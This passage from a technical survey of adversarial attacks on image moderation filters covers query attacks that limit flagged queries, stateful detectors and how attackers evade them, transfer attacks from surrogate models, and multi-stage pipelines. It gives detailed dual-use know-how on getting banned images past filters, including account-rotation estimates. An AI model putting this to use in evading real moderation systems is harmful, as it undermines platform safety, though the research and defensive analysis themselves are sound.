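The OPT row compares stealthy OPT with the original OPT, which is itself a poor attack. Stealthy OPT costs less than ordinary HopSkipJump only when the penalty for a flagged query exceeds about 6,300 base costs. RayS benefits at almost any penalty because both of its versions in the table also stop a search early once the new direction is clearly better than the old one, so the search may finish without any flagged queries.

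Debenedetti and colleagues then tried RayS on a commercial filter for sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, to reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable. The stealthy version needed 311 queries but had only 79 flagged, 2.2 times fewer. If an account survives seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts per picture instead of 25. The filter's provider charged the same price for every query, since customers buy the service to screen such images. The penalty for flagged queries would come from a platform that uses the filter.

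The attack needed larger image changes on real services than on research models. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect this is because the services accept only whole pixel values from 0 to 255. The smallest change an attacker can measure is then 1/255 of the pixel range, and rounding erases many small improvements.

### Any ratio of prices

Binary search suits an attacker when every query costs the same, while single steps are better when only flagged queries have a cost. For most attackers, unflagged queries have some cost, but less than flagged ones. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts the attack to any ratio c\*, the full cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one.

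The search by Salmani and colleagues divides the remaining interval in the proportion 1 : c\*, with the short part on the accepted side, where c\* is the cost of a flagged query divided by that of an unflagged one. If a flagged query costs nine times as much, the attacker tests a point one-tenth of the way from the accepted picture to the rejected one. When c\* is 1, this is a binary search, and as c\* grows, it approaches single steps. If the boundary is equally likely to lie anywhere on the line, they prove that the expected cost is at most on the order of c\* · log(1/τ) / log(c\* + 1), where τ is the desired precision. Binary search costs on the order of c\* · log(1/τ). In their measurements at a ratio of 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

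Salmani and colleagues also found a way to reduce flagged queries in the checks, which Debenedetti and colleagues had thought difficult. They move the centre of HopSkipJump's sampling from the boundary a little way into the accepted region. If only one picture in ten is then rejected, each rejection is more informative and gets nine times the weight of an acceptance in the average. Each answer carries 0.47 bits on average, so the attacker learns about 4.7 bits per flagged query, instead of two at the boundary.

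At a ratio of 1,000, a total cost of 250,000 allows ordinary HopSkipJump only about 500 queries. In one test by Salmani and colleagues with that budget, the median ℓ₂ change was 23.72 for ordinary HopSkipJump and 12.28 with both modifications. At a ratio of 2 and a budget of 10,000, the modifications reduced it only from 2.24 to 2.13. They report total gains of up to 40% in some settings. Their attacks also did better than stealthy HopSkipJump when only flagged queries were counted, the case for which Debenedetti and colleagues had designed it. However, the method adds a setting to tune and assumes that the boundary is nearly flat close to the sampling point.

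Unflagged queries can make up most of an attacker's cost. For X, Salmani and colleagues assume that an attacker needs a new account after ten flagged posts, or after using up a day's 2,400 posts. Stealthy HopSkipJump makes roughly a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones, so the flagged queries require 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Under these assumptions, a flagged query costs only 240 times as much as an unflagged one. The true ratio depends partly on how long the attacker can wait, because an account that reaches the daily limit can be used again the next day. Over ten days, one account would allow 24,000 posts, for a ratio of 2,400.

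### Would the host notice?

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, object that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. They compare attacking a classifier to guessing a password. Most systems lock the account and raise an alert after a few wrong guesses, but researchers usually let their attackers keep guessing. A host that notices an attack can limit uploads more strictly, make its detectors more sensitive or have someone investigate. Even if these measures only delay the attacker, they give the host time to respond.

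The usual reply is that attackers can replace accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that accounts can be bought on a market, and their figure of 12 accounts per picture already allows for bans. On this view, an attacker can continue after an alert by paying for a replacement account.

Which side is right depends on whether the host can connect the accounts. If it reviews them one at a time, it sees 12 users with about seven violations each, perhaps on different days. But all 79 rejected uploads are versions of one picture, which a host could notice by comparing uploads across accounts. The cost formula omits that risk because it applies the same penalty to every flagged query. The penalty should rise during a campaign as the host learns what to look for.

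### Defences that remember earlier queries

*Stateful detection* compares each new query with stored ones. A query attack changes one image in small steps, producing long runs of near-copies that ordinary users rarely send. Unflagged queries also count as evidence, so an attacker who sends over a million more of them to avoid 342 flagged ones gives the detector far more to work with. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of stealth does not account for this kind of monitoring.

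Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the first defence of this type. The detector uses a neural network trained to turn similar-looking pictures into similar short lists of numbers, and it stores the lists from each account's queries. It computes the average distance from a new query's list to its k nearest neighbours in that account's history, and raises an alarm if this average falls below a threshold. The detector compares lists instead of pixels because a slight rotation changes many pixel values, and because comparing pixels would require the host to store complete copies of its users' pictures.

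Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures would cause an alarm. At a million uploads a day, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and they concede that real services may need a lower one. After an alarm, the host cancels the account, either at once or after a random delay that hides which query triggered the alarm. Chen and colleagues measure the strength of the defence by how many accounts an attacker has to open.

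If a detector keeps a separate history for each account, an attacker with many accounts can send one query from each, so that no history contains two similar pictures. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts. To make this fast enough, it reduces each picture to a *fingerprint*. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into short segments, computes a hash of each segment and keeps a selection of these hashes as the fingerprint. A hash is a fixed-length code that shows whether two segments are identical without revealing their content. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with a stored one, the detector raises an alarm.

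If each segment holds 50 values, a 224×224 colour picture has about 3,010 segments. An attacker who changes 100 values affects at most 100 segments, so at least about 2,910 keep the same hashes. A smaller change spread over the whole picture touches every segment, so the system rounds the values before hashing them.

In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight detected most of the attacks within two to six queries, and Boundary Attack within 40 on average. An attacker who is detected can continue from another account with the best image so far, so they also measured the share of all attack queries that the detector caught. Blacklight caught over 90% for every attack except Boundary Attack, while Chen and colleagues' earlier method, which clears the query history after each alarm, caught under 2%. When the host rejected every query that Blacklight detected, the attacks' success rate fell to zero.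 It stayed between 78% and 100% when the host used Chen and colleagues' method instead.

Eykholt and colleagues tested what happens when a single alarm ends the attack. In 100 trials against a small classifier without a detector, Square Attack succeeded every time, after an average of 63 queries. With the Blacklight detector, it succeeded 24 times. When they also trained the classifier on adversarial examples, the attack succeeded 13 times. The two defences work better together because an attack on a more robust classifier needs more queries, and each query is another chance to detect the attack.

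### False alarms

Shared memory lets a defense link an attacker's queries across accounts, but it also compares every harmless upload with every other, which could produce false matches. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 117,577 photographs of landmarks, 10,000 small pictures of everyday objects and 4,890 spoken commands. They found no false matches, even though the landmark set includes many views of the same places.

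Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, got a very different result. Their harmless traffic included stills from fixed cameras, whose backgrounds hardly change between frames. On sequences that combined these stills with ImageNet pictures, Blacklight had an average false-positive rate of 0.42, and most of the false alarms came from the stills. Tuning Blacklight to give no false alarms lowered its average detection rate from 0.91 to 0.54.

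These results are compatible because the similarity between ordinary uploads varies by service. Two tourists' photographs of a tower differ in almost every pixel, while two frames from a fixed camera may be nearly identical. A false-alarm rate measured on one service is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, so a host has to measure it on its own uploads.

Lee and colleagues add a second stage that tracks how the classifier's scores change within a group of similar queries. For camera stills the scores should fluctuate without a pattern, but in an attack they drift because the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. On the same ImageNet sequences, this method had a false-positive rate of 0.06 and detected all the attack queries on average. But it needs at least 15 similar queries before it can test for a trend, and on ImageNet it took about 45 queries to identify an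 attack, which is more than some attacks on undefended classifiers need to finish.

### Claims of complete robustness

Several newer detectors came with claims that no query attack had succeeded against them. Ali, Azad and colleagues tested three of these in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (CVPR Findings, 2026). All three had withstood OARS, a 2023 attack that adapts to the detector and had defeated the earlier generation of detectors, including Blacklight.

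GWAD, the first of the three, looks for typical patterns in the changes from one query to the next. Ordinary Square Attack defeated it on 63.8% of pictures with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01, and on more than 99% with a limit of 0.05. The first figure is more informative because nearly all the successful changes to pictures in that test also met the ℓ₂ limit that GWAD's developers had set. In the second test, only 14.9% of pictures had a successful change within that limit.

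QPA arranges similar queries into graphs and looks for suspicious ones. Square Attack succeeded against it on only 1% of pictures under an ℓ₂ limit, but on 32.5% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. QPA detected 98.1% of the queries in the ℓ∞ test, but the few queries that get through may be enough for an attack to succeed. QPA's developers had tested it with only one ℓ∞ attack.

AdvQDet was the hardest to defeat. It compares pictures using a version of CLIP, a widely used image model, that was further trained to recognise altered copies. Ali and colleagues designed an attack to avoid detection and ran it on 200 ImageNet pictures, restarting it with new random choices on those where it had failed. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 21% of the pictures after one run and 39% after ten. It reached 75.5% after 22 runs, but by then they had raised the limit to 0.09, which made the attack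 easier. The results at 0.05 are enough to disprove the claim of complete robustness.

They then added a simple preprocessor that crops a random part of each picture and enlarges it to the original size. This reduced the attack's success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points:

| Attack on AdvQDet | Success without cropping | Success with random cropping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, limit 0.05 | 21.0% | 11.0% |
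| 10 runs, limit 0.05 | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 22 runs, limit up to 0.09 | 75.5% | 49.0% |

In the ten-run test, cropping also raised the share of queries that AdvQDet detected, from 54.7% to 69.0%. A stronger version of the attack, with 5,000 queries instead of 700 and other adjustments, recovered some of the loss, raising the success rate in a single run from 11% to 17%. So at least part of the benefit of cropping is that the attacker needs more queries.

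Restarts matter because a host can't store queries forever. AdvQDet estimates that storing 100 queries from each of a million users would take about 95 gigabytes, or roughly a kilobyte per query, and the host must compare every new query with the stored ones. Li and colleagues assume that the host deletes old fingerprints every day or two, and QPA resets every 24 hours. If an attacker can make one run after each daily reset, 22 runs take about three weeks. A defence that looks effective against a single run may therefore be much weaker over a month.

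The AdvQDet paper didn't report a false-alarm rate either. Ali and colleagues measured one on German traffic signs, counting an alarm as false when it matched a sign to one of a different kind. At a similarity threshold of 0.90, all the 20 km/h signs and 90.7% of the 30 km/h signs caused false alarms. At 0.95, the figures were 33.3% and 31.8%. After an alarm, AdvQDet returns its stored answer for the most similar earlier picture, so a harmless user could receive the label for a different speed limit.

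Lee and colleagues' detector also withstood OARS, but given the results for GWAD, QPA and AdvQDet, that alone is weak evidence that it would withstand an attack designed against it.

### Attacks with nothing to remember

All these detectors need at least two similar queries, but an attacker can prepare a picture entirely on their own computer and submit only the finished version. The host then has no near-copies in memory to match it against, though there might be a match if someone had recently uploaded the original picture or if the attacker submitted several versions. Chen and colleagues say their method can't detect attacks prepared this way. Ali and colleagues found that ordinary Square Attack succeeded against AdvQDet on 4.5% of pictures, every time with the first query, so only a more robust classifier could have stopped those attacks.

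Chen et al. and Li et al. therefore both propose combining their detectors with a classifier trained on adversarial examples made with other models. Neither defence is enough alone, since a classifier hardened against transferred images can still be vulnerable to an attacker who queries it.

Under the cost formula, a transfer attack can have a low cost per success even if it usually fails. Suppose an attacker has many banned pictures, prepares each one on a surrogate, submits each once and doesn't mind which get through. If a share s of them pass, the attacker incurs an average of (1 − s)/s flagged queries per success, which is nine when s is 10%. Stealthy RayS needed a median of 79 flagged queries per picture on the commercial filter, so transfer needs fewer, roughly speaking, if more than one picture in 80 passes. This doesn't help an attacker who needs one particular picture to pass, because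 repeated versions of it may fail for the same reason and would be visible to a detector with a memory.

The calculation also assumes that building the surrogate took no queries. An attacker who trains one on the target's outputs needs examples that the target rejects as well as ones it accepts, and every rejected example is a flagged query. Debenedetti and colleagues raise this point but don't measure how many flagged queries the training would take.

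## Attacks prepared on surrogate models

Most research on transfer uses image classifiers that anyone can download, and whose weights and gradients are available, instead of training surrogates on the target's outputs.

### From the surrogate to the target

Suppose an attacker wants to get a banned picture past the image host's fast classifier and downloads a ResNet-50 as a surrogate. Downloadable networks usually sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which don't include "banned", so the attacker would first have to retrain the network on labelled examples. Most research tests avoid this step because their surrogates and targets have learned the same classes.

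The attacker then works on the surrogate's *loss* L, a number that grows as the surrogate becomes less confident of the correct class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to that class. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) raises the loss in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient before each one:

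xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. With ε = 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255, a value changes by the full ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction. The attacker saves the result as an image file, which rounds the pixel values to whole numbers, and submits it once.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common conditions, with 1,000 pictures, an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. FGSM fooled the ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the pictures, and I-FGSM fooled it on 99.6%. But FGSM did better on VGG-16, a network neither attack had used, fooling it on 54.6% of the pictures compared with 36.5% for I-FGSM. I-FGSM's ten steps had overfitted to the ResNet-50, exploiting peculiarities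 that VGG-16 doesn't share.

### The first-order account

The simplest explanation of why a change computed on one model can work on another is based on comparing the two models' gradients. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) credit this explanation to a 2019 paper by Demontis and others.

Let g_S and g_T be the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the original picture. For a small change δ, the target's loss is approximately

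L_T(x + δ) ≈ L_T(x) + g_T · δ

where the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Under an ℓ₂ limit of ε, the change that raises the surrogate's loss fastest points straight along its gradient, so the attacker chooses δ = ε · g_S / ‖g_S‖₂. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. The length of g_S cancels, which leaves

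L_T(x + δ) − L_T(x) ≈ ε · ‖g_T‖₂ · cos θ.

The rise in the target's loss is therefore the size of the change, times the length of the target's gradient, times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. Only the cosine depends on the choice of surrogate.

Suppose the fast classifier gives a banned picture a score of 0.8 and rejects any picture that scores 0.5 or above. The loss on this picture is −log 0.8, or 0.22, and the picture passes once the loss exceeds −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose also that the change to the picture has size 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 2.

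| Cosine | Rise in loss | New loss | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.22 | 0.29 | accepted |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.59 | rejected |
| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | rejected |

The attacker needs a cosine of at least 0.47. With a cosine of 0.3, they could still succeed by making a change of size 0.78, compared with the 0.24 that would be enough with a perfect surrogate.

This approximation assumes that the target's gradient stays the same over the whole change, which isn't true even for very simple models. Suppose the target is a logistic regression, which computes its score from a weighted sum of the pixel values. The gradient of its loss is small while the model is confident and grows as the score falls. For a cosine of 0.3, the exact new score is 0.47, while the approximation gives 0.59, so the picture passes when the approximation predicted it would be rejected.

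For deep networks, the error can be in either direction. When FGSM attacks its own surrogate, the cosine is exactly 1, but the single large step failed on half the images in the benchmark. Ten steps, with the gradient recomputed at each, almost never failed. At a perturbation size of 16/255, the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the model behaves on the fully perturbed image.

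Measured cosines can also be very low. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found an average cosine of 0.0062 between the gradients of three surrogates. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026, positive or negative. In the example above, a cosine of 0.0062 would raise the loss by only 0.006. But an attack that used those three surrogates fooled four defended classifiers 30.8% of the time on average.

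The size of the change must be part of the explanation. An ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 allows an ℓ₂ norm of about 24 on a 224×224 colour picture, nearly fifty times the 0.5 in the example. The gradients may also agree better along the attack's path than at its starting point, which a cosine measured at one point would not show. The cosine is more useful for comparing surrogates than for predicting a success rate.

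### What helps

Most improvements to transfer try to keep the attack from relying on features that only the surrogate has. *Momentum* does this by carrying earlier gradients forward:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

The attacker steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁ instead of the sign of the latest gradient. Dividing each round's gradient by its ℓ₁ norm, the sum of its absolute values, gives every round the same weight. With μ set to 1, a common choice, directions that recur across rounds build up and outweigh those that appear in a single round.

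With *input transformations*, the attacker makes the change work on altered copies of the image. In the diverse inputs method, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the change can't depend on exact pixel positions. Later methods shuffle and rotate blocks of the image, mix in other images, or combine several operations.

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for the ResNet-50 and three targets. Swin and ViT are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate. This makes their design quite different from a ResNet's. The last column is for a model that had undergone *adversarial training*, in which developers generate adversarial examples and teach the model to classify them correctly.

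| Attack | ResNet-50 (a surrogate) | Swin | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 19.4% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 45.3% | 27.5% | 41.4% |
| Momentum and four surrogates | 99.4% | 65.3% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

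OPS combines several transformations with random perturbations. It is the strongest attack in this comparison that uses a standard ResNet-50, and its result on ViT is more than six times that of momentum alone.

Smoothing the gradient, so that neighbouring pixels change together, can help against one target and hurt against another. It reduced the momentum attack's success rate on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%, but raised it from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, a defence that passes each picture through an image-generating model to remove small changes before classification. Presumably that model removes smooth changes less effectively.

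### Several surrogates

With a *surrogate ensemble*, the attacker attacks several models together, for instance by averaging their outputs before computing the loss. The first-order account shows why this helps. Suppose the attacker averages the gradients of m surrogates, all of the same length. Each has a cosine of c with the target's gradient, and each pair of surrogates has a cosine of r. The average gradient then has a cosine with the target's gradient of

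c · √(m / (1 + (m − 1)r)).

If c is 0.3 and the surrogates are near-copies of one another, with r at 0.9, using four of them raises the cosine only to 0.31. If the surrogates differ from each other as much as they differ from the target, r is also 0.3, and four surrogates raise the cosine to 0.44. Twenty raise it to 0.52, just above the 0.47 the attacker needed in the example. At this value of r, the cosine can't exceed 0.55 however many surrogates the attacker adds.

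Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred better when prepared on more surrogate models. They used 1,000 pictures that all their models classified correctly, a perturbation limit of 16/255, and eight target models, four of them defended. With momentum, the average success rate was 72.6% with four surrogates and 93.2% with twenty. Adding more than twenty brought only small gains. Using different kinds of surrogates also helped, though not always by much. Four surrogates from four different network families averaged 78.5%, while four from a single family averaged between 65.6% and 76.5%.

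Using twenty surrogates in every round takes five times as much time and memory as using four. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this increase by picking four of the twenty at random in each round. Over ten rounds, the attack uses about 18 different models but computes 40 gradients per picture instead of 200. This raised average success from 72.6% to 88.4% with the time and memory needed for a four-model ensemble.

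### What hinders

Transfer gets harder when the attacker wants one specific wrong label. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that shuffles and rotates image blocks fooled Swin on 84.7% of the pictures when any wrong class counted, but produced the chosen class on only 29.2%, even with 300 rounds instead of ten. The success rate of OPS fell from 96.3% to 24.8%. The exception was L2T, which learns which transformations to apply in each round. It succeeded on 84.3% with a chosen label and 86.4% without one. The easier goal is closer to the image host's situation, where any harmless class will do.

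The effect of different training data is harder to measure, because in these benchmarks the surrogates and targets sort images into the same ImageNet classes. Yang and colleagues come closest to testing this by attacking two commercial vision-language models, Qwen and ChatGLM. They asked each model for a one-word label for 100 pictures, before and after the attack. An ordinary four-surrogate ensemble changed Qwen's label for 40% of the pictures and ChatGLM's for 39%. Random selection from twenty surrogates raised these rates to 52% and 50%. On the eight ImageNet classifiers, the ordinary ensemble had averaged 72.6% and random selection 88.4%.

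Training data can't be the only reason for that drop, since the commercial models also differ in design and purpose. The figures may overstate the attack's success, because any change of label counts as a success. A model that answers "snail" for the original and "mollusc" for the altered copy would count as fooled.

In the table above, adversarially trained models misclassify about 40% of pictures, but most of this is probably ordinary error rather than a sign of a weak defence. In this benchmark, an attack succeeds whenever the target is wrong, even on pictures it would have misclassified anyway, and adversarial training tends to make models less accurate on ordinary pictures. The figure also hardly changes between the weakest attack and a four-surrogate ensemble. Only OPS and a few other attacks push it clearly higher.

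The benchmark's averages need similar care because they include the surrogates themselves. The four-surrogate ensemble averages 66.8% over all 13 models but 52.2% over the nine it didn't use as surrogates. On those nine, momentum with a single surrogate averages 27.7%.

Wang and colleagues mainly criticise how the field compares attacks. When tested under the same conditions, several newer attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that adds gradients from neighbouring points to momentum, presumably because their developers had compared them with weaker alternatives. The label "ResNet-50" is also ambiguous, because a widely used software library has replaced its ResNet weights with versions that are harder to fool.

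### Strongly defended targets

In *RobustBlack* (revised February 2026), Djilani and colleagues argue that researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about which black-box attacks work because they have tested them mostly on undefended models and with large perturbation limits. They ran 13 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with a limit of 4/255, a quarter of the usual size. They count an attack as successful only if it changes the target's answer, which excludes errors the target would make anyway.

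The first comparison was between two ResNet-50s, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. The surrogate was a closely related model, a WideResNet-50-2 with standard training.

| Attack | Standard target, 4/255 | Adversarially trained, 4/255 | Standard target, 16/255 | Adversarially trained, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 57.8% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 10.5% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 71.3% | 1.9% | 94.6% | 12.1% |
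| LGV | 90.1% | 1.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |

LGV trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and saves 40 versions of it along the way to use as an ensemble. On the standard target at 4/255, it beats momentum by 32 percentage points, but this advantage disappears on the adversarially trained target. (Another table in the same paper puts LGV's success there at 2.9%, which is still very low.) A ranking of attacks on undefended models is therefore a poor guide to which attack would work best on a defended one. At 16/255, running momentum for five times as many rounds raised its success on the defended model only from 10.5% to 12.7%.

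The first-order account can explain the collapse. Adversarial training smooths the target's loss, so its gradient is smaller and each change to the input affects the loss less. The training also changes the gradient's direction. Djilani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets align better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the networks have very different architectures.

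An attacker might therefore do better with a robust surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tried this with GHOST, an attack that imitates an ensemble by randomly altering one network's internal connections. Their strongest target was Swin-L, a large transformer trained with adversarial training and extensive data augmentation (many altered copies of each picture).

| Surrogate for GHOST | Success on standard ResNet-50 | Success on robust Swin-L |
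|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-101-2 | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust WideResNet-101-2 | 18.0% | 8.2% |

Across all the attacks tested, robust surrogates raised success on robust targets by an average of 6.4 percentage points and lowered it on the standard target by 35.2.

LGV benefited much less from starting with a robust surrogate because its extra training destroyed that robustness, which supports the explanation. A white-box attack succeeded against all of LGV's saved versions on every test picture, while GHOST's altered networks still withstood it on about half.

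BASES had the highest success rate against Swin-L, at 12.6%. It attacks an ensemble of surrogates and queries the target to adjust the weight of each one. But its robust ensemble included Swin-B, a smaller model that the same developers had trained with the same methods. An attacker without such a similar surrogate could expect a lower success rate, so GHOST's 8.2% is the better estimate for a surrogate of a different design.

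Djilani and colleagues also tested whether resistance to white-box attacks predicts resistance to transfer. Across nine defended models it broadly did, but one exception is relevant to systems built from several parts. The model ranked second against white-box attacks combines the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. Momentum with a standard surrogate fooled it on 2.0% of the pictures, compared with 0.6% for Swin-L alone and 1.7% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that is far weaker against white-box attacks. They suspect that the standard network makes the combined model more vulnerable to attacks prepared on standard surrogates.

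*RobustBlack* shows that high success rates on undefended models don't carry over to defended ones, but it doesn't contradict the gradient-based explanation of transfer. It also leaves open how well the newest attacks would do, because the pure transfer attacks it tests date from 2022 or earlier. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS fooled the adversarially trained model on 60.9% of images. DRA, which retrains the surrogate to bring its gradients closer to the structure of the data, reached 70.8%. Both rates are well above the roughly 40% that appears to be ordinary error. However, that test used a perturbation limit of 16/255, and the work reviewed here includes no result for either attack at 4/255 on a model as strong as Swin-L.

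### What a query total of zero leaves out

A transfer attack may send nothing to the target before the final picture, but it still requires work, of which preparing the picture is usually the smallest part. The momentum method computes ten gradients per picture on one surrogate, and Admix, which mixes in other images, computes about 150. Yang and colleagues selected randomly from twenty surrogates and prepared 1,000 pictures in 5.9 minutes, about a third of a second each, using 14 gigabytes of graphics memory. A more elaborate ensemble method took 93 minutes and did worse.

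Training takes more computation. LGV needs five further passes through the surrogate's training data. An attacker who wants a robust surrogate must either train it adversarially, which means attacking the model at every training step, or find a published one. Many defenders publish their models, and Djilani and colleagues warn that each new defence can become a better surrogate for attacking the others.

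The attacker also needs data. ImageNet surrogates are free because other people collected and labelled the pictures. Nobody publishes a comparable collection labelled by one image host's rules on weapon advertisements, so the attacker has to guess which pictures the host prohibits or query its system to find out. The pictures used to prepare an attack can be less specific. Wang and colleagues describe a method that trains a generator of adversarial changes on paintings or cartoons and then applies it to photographs, but the method still depends on a suitable classifier.

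An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust has to choose between a standard and a robust surrogate. In GHOST's results, the wrong choice cuts success from 49% to 18% on the standard ResNet-50 and from 8% to 0.5% on the robust Swin-L. If these were the only two possible targets, the standard surrogate would give the better chance of success unless the attacker were more than 80% sure of facing Swin-L.

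Finally, the submission may fail. At the momentum attack's success rates under a perturbation limit of 4/255, the previous section's formula gives 0.7 flagged queries per success on the standard ResNet-50, 64 on the adversarially trained one and 178 on Swin-L. The stealthy version of RayS needed 79 on a commercial filter. The comparison is loose because RayS attacked a different system and made a much larger change to the image, but a transfer attack can easily lose its advantage in flagged queries against a strongly defended target.

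An attack's success rate on the surrogate does not show how well it will transfer. Momentum fooled its own ResNet-50 on 99.9% of the benchmark pictures, but the same pictures fooled VGG-16 58% of the time and Swin 28%. An attacker can estimate transfer by keeping a few downloaded models out of the ensemble and testing the finished pictures on them, but the estimate is realistic only if the target resembles those models. For example, tests on a standard ResNet-50 would have given an estimate of 58%, while the success rate against the adversarially trained version of the same network would have been 1.5%.

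## Pipelines in which every stage must be passed

Most of the success rates so far are for attacks on a single model. Here the attacker needs one image that every stage accepts, and the success rates for the separate stages don't determine how often that happens.

### From separate rates to a joint rate

Suppose the image host adds a third classifier after the fast and slow ones. An attacker uses surrogate models to prepare a set of banned pictures, and each classifier, tested alone, accepts 60% of them. If the results are independent, 21.6% of the pictures (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) pass all three. If all three classifiers accept the same pictures, 60% pass.

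A pipeline can reject every picture even when each stage accepts most of them. With ten pictures, the fast classifier might reject numbers 1 to 4, the slow one 5 to 8, and the third 9, 10, 1 and 2. Each classifier accepts six pictures, but no picture passes all three.

For n stages with pass rates p₁, …, pₙ, the joint rate P lies between two limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

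The upper limit holds because a picture that passes every stage also passes the strictest one. The lower limit holds because the share of pictures the pipeline rejects can't exceed the sum of the shares its stages reject. It equals that sum when no two stages reject the same picture.

| Pass rates of the three stages | Lowest joint rate | If independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 0% | 21.6% | 60% |
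| 90%, 90%, 90% | 70% | 72.9% | 90% |
| 95%, 95%, 10% | 0% | 9.0% | 10% |

Independence is a poor default assumption because some pictures are easier to disguise than others. Suppose half of the attacker's pictures are easy and pass each classifier 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and pass 30% of the time. Each classifier still passes 60% overall. But the share that passes all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 37.8%, even if the results are independent within each half. A picture that has passed the fast classifier is probably easy, so its chance of passing the slow classifier is 75%. If it passes both, its chance of passing the third is 84%.

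Stages that share training data or a base model should make this worse. Two classifiers that a host fine-tunes from the same published network start with the same features and are likely to keep many of the same weaknesses. If they also learn from the same labelled pictures, they can pick up the same misleading cues. To first order, their gradients point in similar directions, so a change that raises one loss raises the other. The evidence is indirect and comes from transfer between separate models. BASES, for example, had the highest success rate against Swin-L, and its surrogates included the closely related Swin-B.

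Using very different stages helps the defender, though less than one might expect from the 21.6%, because an attacker can prepare a picture against all of them together. Suppose n stages have gradients of equal length at right angles to each other. To raise every loss by the same amount, the attacker adds up the n separate changes, and by Pythagoras the ℓ₂ size of the sum is √n times that of one. In the previous section's example, a change of 0.24 was enough for one classifier when the attacker had a perfect surrogate. Three such classifiers would require about 0.4. This assumes perfect surrogates and constant gradients, and it fails if the gradients oppose each other, since a change that helps the attacker at one stage then hurts at another.

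To measure the real joint pass rate, a host has to send the same pictures through every stage, with early rejection switched off, and count those that pass them all.

### Searching one stage at a time

Early rejection also limits what an attacker can learn. If the fast classifier rejects a picture, the slow one never scores it, so the attacker doesn't find out whether it would have passed the slow one.

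Suppose one random change in 100 gets a picture past the fast classifier and one in 200 gets it past the slow one, independently. An attacker who sees only "rejected" needs a change that gets past both, which takes 100 × 200 = 20,000 tries on average. If the host reveals which classifier rejected the picture, the attacker can find a change that passes the fast classifier, keep it, then look for a second change that passes the slow one. This takes 100 + 200 = 300 tries on average. At seven violations per account, the blind search uses up about 2,860 accounts, and the separate searches use up about 43.

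The average of 300 tries depends on the two solutions not interfering. This is plausible if the stages examine different parts of the input, such as a picture and its caption. But two image classifiers process the same pixels, so the second change may undo the first. If a change made for the slow classifier leaves the first solution intact with probability s, the average becomes 100 + 200/s. With s at 0.1, the attacker needs 2,100 tries, still far fewer than 20,000. With s at 0.01, the first solution is no more likely to survive than a random change is to work, so knowing which stage rejected an input doesn't help the attacker.

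The figure of 20,000 tries isn't guaranteed either. If every change that passes the slow classifier also passes the fast one, a blind search needs only 200.

A host should therefore return the same message for every rejection and record which stage rejected the picture only in its own logs. It should also hide the difference in response time, either by running every stage or by delaying the answer. This requires extra computing or waiting, and users whose harmless pictures the filter rejects get a less helpful message.

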